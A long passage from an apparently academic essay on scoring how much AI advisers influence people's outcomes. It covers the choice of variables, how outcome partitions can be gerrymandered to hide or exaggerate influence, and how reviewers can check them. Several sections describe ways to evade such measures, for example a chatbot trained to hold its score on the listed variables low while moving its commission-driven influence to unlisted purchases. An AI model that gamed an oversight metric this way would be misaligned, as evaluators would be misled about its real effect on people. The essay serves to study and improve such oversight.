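Suppose that 80% of customers rate audits as critical before they use the adviser. Over the next year it persuades many of them that audits are just paperwork, and the figure falls to 40%. A new survey no longer puts audits on the list of concerns. The adviser still changes the chance of an audit by 60 percentage points, but the score no longer counts that influence because the adviser changed what customers care about.

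This seems to be the most serious of the three charges, because better data on the listed variables would not reveal the problem. Oberman distinguishes drift in what people want from the growing reliance he models. Someone who becomes too reliant keeps the same goals but loses the ability to pursue them, while someone whose wants have drifted can still act freely towards different goals. He leaves this drift, including how to define and measure it, to future work. Evaluators have three partial remedies in the meantime.

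Evaluators can settle the list of concerns before people use the adviser, so that it can't remove a variable by changing anyone's mind. Oberman does something similar when he measures a person's loss by what that person valued at the start. But an old list may ignore good reasons for caring about something new. A patient who learns from a chatbot that high blood pressure is dangerous may start to care about hers, and an evaluator who kept her old list would give the chatbot no credit for helping her lower it. If millions of people already use the adviser, it may also be too late to find out what they wanted before.

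Asking people who haven't used the adviser gives an up-to-date list of concerns. But these people may differ from users in other ways, such as being older, distrusting technology or needing less advice. The adviser can also influence them indirectly, through friends who use it or articles written with its help. An evaluator could reduce the differences between the groups by choosing at random who gets access, but few developers would keep a large group of people away from a popular product for years.

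The evaluator can also treat the change in concerns as an outcome. If 80% of people without access to the adviser rate audits as critical and only 40% of people with access do, the adviser has a distance of 0.4 on that variable. This reveals the drift but doesn't show whether people learned something or were misled. Someone also still has to decide which concerns to ask about, because a survey that leaves out audits can't detect that people have stopped caring about them.

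The remedies work best together. In the example, the evaluator would report that the distance on audits was 0.6 under the old list, that the new list omits audits, and that the share of people who care about them fell by 40 points. Readers could then see that the score under the new list looks better only because people's concerns have changed. No measure of influence can settle whether people's earlier or later concerns should count, because that is a question about values.

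### Choosing variables without asking people

All three charges would be much weaker if an evaluator could choose the variables without relying on anyone's concerns. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly for purposes other than scoring advisers.

#### Very many variables

Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables includes the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Hardly anyone cares about most of these. They are on the list because an AI that gained great power would probably disturb some of them, so the designer doesn't have to foresee which human concern it would harm. An AI looking for a loophole would have to leave millions or billions of variables undisturbed at once.

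Each combination of values is one cell, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest measuring impact by the largest change in the probability of any cell:

R = max over w of |P(w | AI on) − P(w | AI off)|

With so many cells, this formula can give a tiny value for a large change. Suppose there are only 20 yes/no variables, each as random as a fair coin, which makes about a million cells. If the AI makes one variable certain, half the cells go from a probability of one in a million to two in a million and the rest go to zero, so R is about 0.000001. The total variation distance is 0.5, because it allows events that combine many cells. The formula would still give a large value if the AI forced the world into one particular cell, which is closer to what Armstrong and Levinstein feared. They also say that softer versions of the formula could work.

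The approach is better suited to an AI that might reorganise the planet than to one that gives advice, because an adviser could decide an election without affecting Io. To let an AI be useful at all, Armstrong and Levinstein also consider exempting the content of its messages. They would compare a world in which the AI sent a message with one in which the same message came from a random source. They acknowledge that the message can still be very dangerous. An adviser influences events only through its messages, so the exemption would remove everything the evaluator wants to measure.

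An outside evaluator would also struggle to calculate the score. The original proposal involves billions of variables, but nobody needs to measure them because the AI estimates R itself. An evaluator who doesn't trust that estimate would need an impossible amount of data.

Human judgement is still needed to pick variables that are "broad" and "diverse", to decide which are too closely connected to the AI, and to divide continuous quantities such as air pressure into cells. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a related difficulty with concepts. They know of no easy way to exclude artificial concepts, such as "Nothing happens if the AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on", while keeping natural ones.

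Their second proposal uses a wide set of utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how good it is. The evaluator finds the function whose expected value changes most when the AI is on:

R = max over u and S of |E(u | S, AI on) − E(u | S, AI off)|

Here S is any set of other facts about the world, such as the day's weather. In the firm's case, we can leave S out and compare its two messages. The messages are equally good for someone who gives a launch a value of 1 and values nothing else. They differ by 0.3 for someone who values only avoiding an unaudited launch, and by 0.6 for someone who values only audits, so R is at least 0.6.

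The set can't include every function, because if it included all those with values between 0 and 1, R would equal the total variation distance on the most detailed description of the world, which is 1 for any two messages. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude functions that depend directly on whether the AI is on. They suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could choose a set likely to contain what humans really value, with others added in case of gaps. This covers concerns that a survey might miss, but it requires trusting a machine's account of human values.

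Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measuring how easily someone could detect that the AI had ever been on. The evaluator imagines revealing random facts about the world, perhaps 50 years later, until the evidence favours one answer by more than ten to one. If very few facts are enough, the impact was large. This method doesn't require a list of human concerns, but it counts traces whether or not they matter. A harmless chatbot whose conversations sit in millions of archives would be easy to detect, while an adviser that changed one crucial decision in private might leave almost no trace. They admit that the ten-to-one threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and someone also has to decide what counts as one fact.

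#### The most informative grouping

Hoel's answer to a different problem, finding the best scale at which to describe a system, is to let the system's own behaviour select the grouping. He uses effective information, which measures how much a system's present state determines its next one. The calculation imagines setting the system to each of its states equally often, and takes the mutual information between the state chosen and the state that follows:

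EI = I(present state; next state), with every present state equally likely

Hoel then searches all possible groupings for the one with the highest effective information. If that grouping has more effective information than the ungrouped description, he calls the result causal emergence.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four states. Each of the first three leads at random to any of those three, and the fourth always leads to itself. Merging the first three leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises the effective information from 0.81 bits to 1 bit.

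This is consistent with the rule that merging cells can't raise mutual information, because the frequencies have changed. The calculation sets the system to the fourth state a quarter of the time before the merger and half the time after it. If it had done so half the time all along, the ungrouped system would also have scored 1 bit.

Some groupings reduce effective information. Yuan and colleagues also describe a network of four on/off elements, A, B, C and D. The next values of C and D depend on A and B, with some randomness, and the next values of A and B depend on C and D in the same way. The network has 16 states and 1.15 bits of effective information. Merging A with B and C with D leaves four states, but there are several ways to decide which pairs of values count as "on". One way gives 1.55 bits and another gives 0.18. Hoel's method would select the first because it gives more effective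 information, regardless of what people find interesting.

An evaluator of advisers could borrow the idea by choosing the outcome variable that has the most mutual information with the messages. Of the ways to divide the firm's four outcomes into two cells, this rule selects "audited or not" even if every stakeholder had forgotten about audits, which is an advantage over a survey. But the same rule would rank the adviser that picks the colour of leaflets above the one that makes a mayoral candidate a strong favourite, because it is based on how much the adviser controls an outcome, whether or not the outcome matters to anyone.

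Maximising effective information can also produce a misleading description. Liu and Zhang report the criticism that it lets a distorted map obscure the territory. A small invented example shows how. Suppose managers are reliant on an adviser, curious about it or sceptical of it, and change from month to month like this:

| This month | Reliant next month | Curious next month | Sceptical next month |
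|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Curious | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Sceptical | 0% | 25% | 75% |

With three separate states, the effective information is 0.73 bits. Merging curious and sceptical managers into one "independent" state raises it to 0.76 bits, the highest of any grouping. The calculation gives curious and sceptical managers equal weight, so it puts an independent manager's chance of becoming reliant at 10% a month. But only a quarter of independent managers are curious after the first month, so the real rate is 5%. Over a year, the merged description predicts that 72% of independent managers will become reliant, but only 46% do.

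Yuan and colleagues defend the equal weights as a way to separate how the system works from how often each state occurs. That is a good reason to use them for studying a mechanism, but not for predicting what will happen to real managers, who are mostly sceptical.

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, respond to critics who called the equal weights an unjustified assumption or said the measure captured explanation rather than real causation. They tested more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics, and found that grouping could strengthen causes on all of them. They argue that this is because the measures all combine how reliably a cause produces its effect with how rarely the effect happens without it, and grouping can improve both. Effective information was the most conservative of these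 measures.

This is good evidence that causal emergence doesn't depend on one formula. But it doesn't give an evaluator a neutral way to group outcomes, because the calculations still have to assume how often each possible cause occurs. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), by one of the theory's founders, accepts that most possible groupings describe a system's workings badly, and calls the original theory incomplete partly because it relied on effective information.

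According to Liu and Zhang, later versions of the theory also require grouped states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy, which someone has to choose. They conclude that searching for the best grouping reduces dependence on the observer only after the observer has chosen which property to improve and which groupings to allow. Even then, several groupings may tie for best.

#### Agreement across every utility function

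Oberman avoids choosing among utility functions by ranking one situation above another only if it is at least as good under every possible utility function. A person has at least as much power in the first situation if they could achieve at least as much there, whatever they wanted. This leaves many cases unranked. For example, he describes a wealthy but housebound person and a poor but mobile one, each of whom can do things the other can't.

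Where the ranking applies, it holds whatever the person values. Oberman proves that relying more on an adviser never increases what a person can guarantee for themselves, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway.

The same test ranks very few advisers by influence. Suppose one adviser counts as more influential than another only if its choice of message makes at least as large a difference to expected value under every utility function. Then the less influential adviser must change all the probabilities in the same proportions as the more influential one, or in exactly the opposite direction, and by no more. An adviser that changed the firm's outcomes in the same pattern but half as much would rank below the original. One that raised the chance of deployment from 50% to 51% and did not affect audits would not, because the original does not change the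 chance of deployment, so an investor who cares only about deployment would find the new adviser more influential.

Most people would still say that a 60-point shift in audits is the larger influence. To justify that, they have to exclude some utility functions or give them less weight. Oberman likewise breaks ties with an extra input, such as one particular utility function. A list of stakeholder variables can provide part of the justification, because it excludes utility functions that depend on anything else.

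### The comparison with entropy in physics

Thermodynamic entropy depends on human choices, yet physicists have long used it to make testable predictions. It helps to determine which changes can happen by themselves because, by the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that entropy belongs to a description of a system rather than to the atoms alone, and called it "anthropomorphic".

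Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, explains this with equal amounts of two gases in a divided container. If the gases are different, removing the divider and letting them mix raises the entropy by about 5.8 joules per kelvin for one mole in total, however similar they are, but the entropy doesn't rise at all if both sides hold the same gas.

Jaynes then imagines that argon comes in two kinds, which differ only in whether they dissolve in an undiscovered element called Whifnium. Until someone discovers Whifnium, physicists can't tell the two kinds apart, so they assign no entropy to mixing them. Afterwards, other physicists can assign 5.8 joules per kelvin to the same mixing. Both groups are right, because entropy describes all the arrangements of atoms that share the values of the chosen variables, and the two groups have chosen different variables.

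The predictions can still be tested. If an experimenter chooses variables with reproducible relations between them, such as pressure, volume and temperature, the entropy for those variables obeys the second law as long as nobody manipulates a variable outside the set. If someone secretly did, the experimenter might see an apparent violation.

Similarly, with an influence score, the firm's investor and its customer can both be right about the same adviser, and an unlisted variable can cause a surprise. Suppose a new law bans the sale of unaudited products, playing the same role as Whifnium in the argon example. The investor, who saw no influence on deployment, now finds that firms that received message 2 can sell their products and many that received message 1 can't.

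The comparison with physics fails in three ways. Physicists who choose variables poorly tend to find out, because the relations between those variables stop being reproducible, but an evaluator who leaves out audits may predict deployment correctly for years without learning that anything is missing. An adviser may also change what its users care about, whereas argon can't change whether a physicist cares about Whifnium. Finally, physicists lose nothing by adopting a colleague's variables, while an investor who agrees to count audits may have to pay for them.

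Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, criticised attempts to prove the second law by dividing a system's microscopic states into cells. He argued that the change these proofs found came only from the division and had no physical significance, since the grouped and ungrouped descriptions made the same predictions about anything an experimenter could observe. His view therefore supports choosing variables that people can observe and control, but not a cut-off that makes a difference only to the score.

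### When the score is informative

A high score shows that the adviser changed something on the list, provided that whoever recorded the outcomes did so without seeing the messages and that chance can't explain the result. People can still disagree about whether the change was good.

A low score needs more:

- *The list came first.* The evaluator fixed it before seeing any results, and reports scores on both the old and the new list if people's concerns have changed since.
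- *The test could have found an effect.* With 500 trials for each message and an outcome that happens about half the time, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With 50 trials for each, it is about 20 points, so a result of zero would mean very little.
- *People with opposing interests accept the variables.* If Alice's supporters and Bob's supporters both want to know whether the adviser affects who wins, the choice of variable doesn't favour either side.
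- *Reasonable changes don't reverse the result.* If the chatbot has no influence on recovery within one week but a large influence within two, the evaluator should publish both figures.
- *The conclusion names the variables.* "The choice of message changes the chance of deployment by at most 6 points" is a claim that someone could prove wrong, while "the adviser has little influence" is too vague to test.

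## How a partition can make influence look small

An evaluator can record every outcome accurately and make no arithmetic mistakes, yet still make an influential adviser look harmless by how they group the outcomes. A partition is gerrymandered if its boundaries, by design or by accident, make influence look smaller than a fair partition would. The term comes from politics, where politicians redraw electoral districts to win their party more seats with the same votes.

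Most of the methods below also have honest uses, so finding one in an evaluation doesn't prove bad faith.

### Merging outcomes that move in opposite directions

The firm's adviser scores zero on deployment because each cell merges an outcome that rises by 30 points with one that falls by 30. Merging outcomes can also understate influence when the changes only partly cancel. If one outcome rises by 30 points and the other falls by 25, the merged cell changes by only 5.

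An evaluator may have good reasons to merge cells. 100 trials are too few to fill many cells, and an investor may have asked only about the launch date. But a broad label such as "other" or "resolved" deserves a closer look. A company that runs a customer service chatbot might count a case as resolved when the customer stops writing, which puts people who got a refund in the same cell as people who gave up. The merger is more suspicious if the evaluator recorded the difference, merged the outcomes afterwards and left the separate counts out of the appendix, because a shortage of data doesn't explain the omission, even if it explains the merger.

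### Moving a threshold

Suppose a chatbot leads people to take more of a painkiller, so that everyone's weekly dose goes up by half a standard deviation. If the doses roughly follow a normal distribution, the measured effect depends on where the evaluator draws the line:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the old average | Above it before | Above it after | Rise in points | After ÷ before |
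|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the old median) | 50% | 69.1% | 19.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.5 | 4.6 |

The largest rise any threshold can show is 19.7 points, which is the total variation distance between the two full distributions. A threshold at the old median shows nearly all of the influence, while one at three standard deviations shows about a fortieth.

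A doctor might choose the extreme threshold for the good reason that only very high doses are dangerous. But the doctor would also want to know that dangerous doses have become more than four times as common, and could not tell this from "0.5 points" alone.

If almost nobody crosses a threshold in the baseline, grouping outcomes by that threshold may hide the chatbot's influence. With 1,000 people in each group, the evaluator would expect about one dangerous dose without the chatbot's influence and six with it, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The evaluator could truthfully report "no significant effect" even though everyone in the influenced group had increased their dose.

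### Adding up opposed groups

Suppose two parties have the same number of supporters, and an adviser raises turnout among one party's supporters from 50% to 70% and lowers it among the other's from 50% to 30%. The changes cancel, so overall turnout stays at 50%. But if everyone who votes chooses their own party, the election goes from a tie to a 70–30 win.

An evaluator may have only the total, because ballots are secret and many electoral rolls don't list party membership. Small studies have a similar problem, because dividing 400 people into eight groups leaves only 25 people per message in each group.

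Readers can't detect this from the total, because half the people vote in either case. They have to look at which groups the evaluator reported separately. A breakdown by age would also show no effect if both parties' supporters were of similar ages. An evaluation is therefore less thorough than it looks if it reports results by age, sex and region but not by the characteristic that divides people on the issue.

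When outcomes are on a numerical scale, an unchanged average with a much wider spread suggests that the adviser is moving people in opposite directions. Suppose opinions of a policy have a standard deviation of 20 on a 100-point scale, and the adviser moves a random half of people up by 20 points and the rest down by 20. If few people reach the ends of the scale, the average stays the same, but the standard deviation rises to about 28.

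### Scoring variables one at a time

Red and Blue are competing for the two chambers of a parliament. The adviser's message decides only whether the same party wins both:

| Result | After message 1 | After message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red wins both chambers | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue wins both chambers | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red wins the lower chamber, Blue the upper | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue wins the lower chamber, Red the upper | 0 | 0.5 |

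Red wins each chamber half the time after either message, so each chamber scores zero on its own. The two chambers scored together give 1 bit, as in the earlier example where the firm's adviser decided only whether deployment and an audit went together. Voters have reason to care whether one party wins both chambers, because a government that faces a hostile chamber may be unable to pass its laws.

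Scoring the variables in pairs would reveal this influence, but not every influence of this kind. Suppose there are three yes/no variables, and the message decides only whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Each variable and each pair scores zero, but the three together score 1 bit. With 20 variables, an evaluator could score more than a million different sets.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes the same pattern in software that classifies people. In its example, half the population is black and half is white, half of each race are men, and the software gives a positive result only to black men and white women. Half of each race and half of each gender get a positive result, so the software looks fair by race and by gender, but no black woman ever gets a positive result.

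The example is extreme, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) adds that the problem can arise without malicious intent.

Evaluators can honestly choose to score variables separately, because separate scores need much less data and are easier to read. But these scores can miss influence when the message changes how the variables relate to each other. In the parliament example, the chambers always agree after message 1 and never agree after message 2. Readers can't check for such a change if the evaluator publishes only separate scores.

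### Averaging in irrelevant variables

An adviser that shifts one variable by 60 points and leaves 99 others unchanged has an average influence of 0.6 points. If the evaluator had recorded only ten variables, including the one that shifted, the average would have been 6 points. An evaluator can therefore bring the average as close to zero as they like by adding variables that the advice could not affect.

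Random error makes the effect even harder to see. Suppose each outcome occurs about half the time, and the evaluator runs 500 trials for each message. Chance would then produce an average difference of about 2.5 percentage points in each variable the adviser doesn't affect. The average over all 100 variables would be about 3.1 points, compared with 2.5 for an adviser that affected nothing.

A long list of outcomes is often safer than a short one, so the problem is averaging across the list. Readers have reason to be wary if an evaluation reports the average change but not the largest one, or if it includes several versions of the same unaffected variable. An evaluator who asks about satisfaction in five slightly different ways and averages the answers with a single audit result gives satisfaction five times the weight of the audit.

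### Stopping before the effect arrives

Of the products the firm launches, 80% are unaudited after message 1 and 20% are unaudited after message 2. If 40% of unaudited products and 10% of audited ones fail within two years, the failure rate is 34% after message 1 (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%) and 16% after message 2, a difference of 18 points.

If only one failure in 20 happens within the first three months, an evaluator who stops at that point will find failure rates of 1.7% and 0.8%. The difference has shrunk to 0.9 points, although the adviser did the same thing.

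Few evaluators can wait two years, since the firm has to decide much sooner whether to keep using the adviser. But if failures are still becoming more common when the records end, that suggests the evaluator stopped too early. A large change in a cause with only a tiny change in its expected effect suggests the same. If audits shift by 60 points and failures by less than 1, either audits hardly matter or most of the failures haven't happened yet.

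Running a study for longer doesn't help if it records the wrong variable. An evaluator who records attitudes when people care about actions may still miss the influence. One who records only the state of Oberman's task will miss it too, because that state never changes.

### Adding outcomes that cannot happen

Suppose an evaluator gives each outcome a value from 0 to 100, and the adviser raises the expected value from 50 to 75. To put this gain in proportion, the evaluator divides it by the gap between the baseline and the worst outcome on the list:

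25 / (50 − 0) = 50%

The evaluator then adds a disaster with a value of −10,000, which has no chance of happening with or without the adviser:

25 / (50 + 10,000) = 0.25%

The adviser's effect is the same, but its score is now 200 times lower. By imagining a worse disaster, the evaluator could bring the score as close to zero as they wanted.

Some AI alignment researchers reported this problem with a more complicated measure of optimisation, meaning how far a process pushes the world towards preferred outcomes. They took the baseline's expected value above the worst outcome, calculated the share of it that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and converted that share to bits:

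score = −log₂(share)

They said that adding an impossible, very bad outcome could make this score arbitrarily low, because nearly all the baseline's value would then come from avoiding that outcome. They reasoned that the process would get no credit, since the outcome was certain to be avoided anyway.

That explanation fits the simple ratio above, but not the formula the researchers wrote down. Suppose two outcomes, worth 1 and 0, are equally likely in the baseline, and the process achieves the better one. All of the baseline's value above the worst outcome comes from the better one, so the share is 1 and the score is 0 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 changes the share to 1,001/2,001 and raises the score to almost 1 bit. The researchers were right that the measure is too sensitive to outcomes that never happen, but the direction of the error depends on the formula.

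An evaluator might reasonably include a disaster such as human extinction, for example to put studies of very different advisers on one scale. But including it can make influence look small. Readers can recognise this problem when the worst outcome sets the scale but has zero probability after every message.

#### Why mutual information is immune

Mutual information is a sum with one term for each combination of message and outcome. An impossible outcome has zero probability after every message, so each of its terms has the form 0 log 0, which counts as 0 by convention. Adding an impossible outcome therefore doesn't change the mutual information, however terrible that outcome would be. It doesn't change the total variation distance either, because the outcome's probability is the same after every message.

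Dividing mutual information by another quantity to put it on a scale from 0 to 1 can remove this protection. The firm's adviser scores 0.278 bits, which is 14% of the 2-bit limit for four cells. If the evaluator adds 12 cells for impossible outcomes, the limit doubles to 4 bits and the same adviser's score falls to 7% of the limit.

The most common way to normalise mutual information is to divide it by the average entropy of the two variables. In the firm's case, the entropies are 1 bit for the message and 2 bits for the outcome, so the result is 0.278/1.5, or 19%. Impossible outcomes don't affect this figure, because they add nothing to the entropy, but irrelevant outcomes that do happen lower it. If the evaluator also records ten unrelated coin tosses, the entropy of the outcome rises to 12 bits, the average rises to 6.5 bits and the result falls to 4%.

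Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, criticise this kind of division when it is used to score an algorithm's grouping of objects against the correct grouping. The average entropy depends partly on the algorithm's answer, so dividing by it can change which algorithm appears to be best. They recommend dividing by the entropy of the correct grouping alone, which is the same for every algorithm. For an adviser, the equivalent is to divide by the entropy of the message.

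### Choosing the partition after seeing the results

An evaluator can look at many partitions and publish the one with the lowest score. Suppose the adviser shifts each of 20 outcomes by 6 percentage points, and each outcome would otherwise happen about half the time. With 500 trials per message, each estimate has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.1 points on average. The evaluator could publish that estimate and conclude that the adviser has no influence, even though it shifts all 20 outcomes.

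Evaluators may also regroup outcomes for honest reasons, such as finding that two labels mean the same thing or that a question confused half the participants. These reasons would usually be just as good if the change had raised the score. An odd cut-off, such as "recovered within 17 days", is harder to explain, and so is the omission of a variable that the evaluator used in earlier work.

This evaluator can change only what readers see, not what the adviser did. If someone else measures the chosen outcome again with new participants, the estimate will probably come out close to 6 points, because the low figure was mostly luck. (A second study would not expose a merger that hides real changes, since the same changes would cancel again.)

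### Training an adviser against a published list

A developer can also lower a score by changing the adviser. Suppose a chatbot's owner earns the same commission when a patient books a private consultation and when a patient buys a food supplement. The evaluator's published list includes bookings but not supplements. At first, the chatbot raises both by 10 points. The developer then trains it to earn as much as possible while changing bookings by no more than 1 point:

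| | Change in bookings (listed) | Change in supplement purchases (unlisted) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| After training | 1 point | 19 points | 20 points |

The published score has fallen by 90%, although the owner's income hasn't fallen. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whichever messages earn commission without affecting bookings. The developer may want to stop the chatbot from pushing private consultations, and the chatbot doesn't need any information about the list.

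Repeating the evaluation won't reveal the problem, because the chatbot does have little effect on bookings. A better clue is that the chatbot earns as much as before, even though its measured influence is much lower.

The adviser could also satisfy a list of separate scores by affecting only combinations of outcomes, as in the two-chamber parliament. Research on fairness provides some evidence that training can leave such gaps. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments in which common methods of making classifiers fair often met the requirement for each listed group but still violated it substantially for combinations of those groups. A good result on a list therefore may not extend beyond it. The experiments don't show that training moved the unfairness into the combinations, since the unfairness may have been there from the start.

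#### What happens to concerns that nobody listed

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a related problem mathematically. People value several features of the world but give an AI a goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one feature eventually means giving up some of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI settles on the best possible state for its goal, every feature the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were any higher, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources to improve one that the goal includes.

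One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's goal includes only the first two. The overall value is the sum of the four features, whose squares can add up to at most 100.

Suppose that no feature can fall below zero, and that the two listed features, revenue and engagement, start at 2 each, while the other two, diversity and well-being, start at about 6.8 each. The total is 17.6. As the system gradually shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four features are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. Anyone who stopped watching at the peak would think the goal was working well.

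#### How far the argument goes

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth asks when pursuing an incomplete goal of this kind does harm. He accepts the proof about the neglected features but rejects part of the case built on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the overall result becomes arbitrarily bad if a neglected feature can fall far enough. Neth objects that the feature may not be able to fall that far. He adds that their condition excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although an incomplete goal could obviously do harm even with such a limit.

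In his own example, people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

A system that cares only about happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If both started at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off even though they lose all the beauty. A system with a complete goal would have left them better off still, with about 3.3 of each.

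Neth proposes a different condition. Suppose the goal omits something that is now above its lowest level, and the world would be worse than it is now if that thing fell to its lowest level, whatever else improved. Then pursuing the goal far enough will leave people worse off than when they started. He finds this condition plausible because the world is now at least somewhat balanced. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers may at first get more good research, but will eventually get many versions of the same paper.

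The argument has limits, most of which Neth acknowledges. It concerns the long run, and predicting how soon the harm arrives would require further assumptions. An incomplete goal may do good for a while, and it may never do harm if nobody pursues it very hard. In the real world, outside events can also keep a system from driving a neglected feature to its minimum, though Neth thinks relying on that would be unwise.

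A published influence score also differs from the goals in this model. To apply the proof, we could treat "how little the adviser disturbs this concern" as the feature that people value. But the proof requires a trade-off, and an adviser trained only to have a low score doesn't face one. It can refuse every request without disturbing any concern, listed or unlisted. The trade-off appears when training also rewards something that requires influence, as with the chatbot's commissions.

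Neth's argument therefore gives reason to distrust a low score from an adviser that has to persuade people to succeed, especially after a lot of training. It is a much weaker reason to distrust a low score from an adviser that gains nothing by influencing anyone. Extending the list of measures would help with supplements, but Neth warns that even a large set can omit something that matters if nobody knows how to measure it.

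### Partitions that exaggerate influence

Some people want an adviser to look powerful, such as a company that sells persuasion to advertisers, a rival developer, or a campaigner who wants the adviser banned. A cautious evaluator may also prefer to overestimate influence, on the reasonable view that missing a dangerous adviser is worse than delaying a safe one.

Several of the same methods can also make influence look large. If an evaluator reports only the highest estimate from the 20 outcomes that the adviser shifts by 6 points each, that estimate would average 11.9 points, about double the true effect. In the painkiller example, "dangerous doses more than quadruple" and "dangerous doses rise by 0.5 points" are both correct, and someone who wants to alarm readers will publish only the ratio. Ending measurement right after a conversation can also exaggerate the effect on opinions that return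 to normal within a week.

Very fine partitions exaggerate influence, even if nobody intends them to. Jerdee and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithm puts every object in its own group. The result contains no information about the correct groups, but standard mutual information gives it the highest possible score. In their tests, traditional versions of the measure also favoured algorithms that found too many groups. An adviser's score rises in the same way when almost every trial falls in its own cell.

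An evaluator can also define a cell to fit the results. Kearns and colleagues point out that someone could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Similarly, an evaluator could take all the outcomes that happened to be more common after message 1, treat them as a single event and report a large difference in its probability. Such an event is just a list of results. It usually has no description that someone could have written before the trials, such as "the firm commissioned an audit", and the difference will mostly disappear in a second set of trials.

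## Checking a partition that someone else has drawn

A reader who sees only the finished score usually can't tell whether the evaluator used any of these methods. A reviewer who can get the evaluator's documents and data can run four tests, each of which misses things that another can find. The first requires only documents, the second requires more detailed records of outcomes, and the last two also require some agreement about which partitions are worth considering.

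### Comparing it with a dated registration

A preregistration is a public, dated plan that researchers file before they collect data. The reviewer compares the plan with the published evaluation and lists every difference in the variables, cut-offs, baseline, follow-up period and rules for leaving out cases. This comparison is the best protection against an evaluator who measures 20 outcomes and publishes only the lowest result.

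*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies that use AI systems as participants. Researchers would record the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome and the rules for excluding responses. They would also confirm that they had not started collecting data.

Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked results that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. Evaluators who test an adviser on simulated readers could do the same, because another run takes seconds and costs pennies.

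*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that randomly assign access to an AI system. Under its guidelines, researchers should choose one primary outcome in advance, or a composite with justified weights, and should report both analyses if they later change the outcome. A reviewer could then see whether the change lowered an adviser's score.

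A registration may not protect readers, because the evaluator could have tried many partitions privately and registered only the one that gave the lowest score. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and which models they tried. Someone evaluating an adviser should also disclose how many partitions they or anyone else scored. People can lie about this, but a dated record makes lying riskier.

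Second, a partition can hide influence even if nobody looked at results before choosing it. The firm's evaluator could register "deployed or not" as the only primary outcome, follow the plan exactly and still report zero influence.

The usual evidence for preregistration is also less reassuring here. Vaccaro cites studies which found that registered research tends to report smaller effects and more often reports no effect. That is a good sign in fields that reward researchers for finding effects, but an evaluator who wants an adviser to look harmless benefits from finding none.

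The trial guidelines set a strict standard of p < 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. This makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes it easier to report "no significant effect". For a claim of little influence, the plan should state in advance how small a change would count as negligible, and the evaluator should then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. The guidelines suggest considering this method, called equivalence testing, for small effects. It takes a lot of data. Showing that the chance of deployment changes by less than 2 percentage points would take about 3,400 trials for each message, using the usual 90% interval, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

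### Splitting the cells

For the second test, the reviewer needs more detail about outcomes than the published partition gives. The reviewer splits each cell by another recorded feature of the outcomes and checks whether the proportions within the cell depend on the message.

With 1,000 firms, half of which receive each message, the "deployed" cell would typically look like this:

| Firms that deployed | After message 1 | After message 2 |
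|---|---|---|
| Without an audit | 200 | 50 |
| With an audit | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 250 | 250 |

The totals match, but the share with an audit rises from 20% to 80%. The "delayed" cell has the same pattern, so the split shows the 0.278 bits of within-cell influence that the published score misses.

To test whether chance explains this, the reviewer can use the shuffling check described earlier, moving messages only between firms in the same cell. This leaves the published score unchanged, so it isolates what the partition leaves out. With 1,000 firms, chance would contribute only about 0.001 bits on average.

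If the evaluator kept no record of audits, the reviewer can follow up on a sample of cases. A reviewer who contacted 50 of the firms that deployed after each message would find a difference of about 60 points, with a margin of error of about 16. A sample that small would often miss a difference of 10 points.

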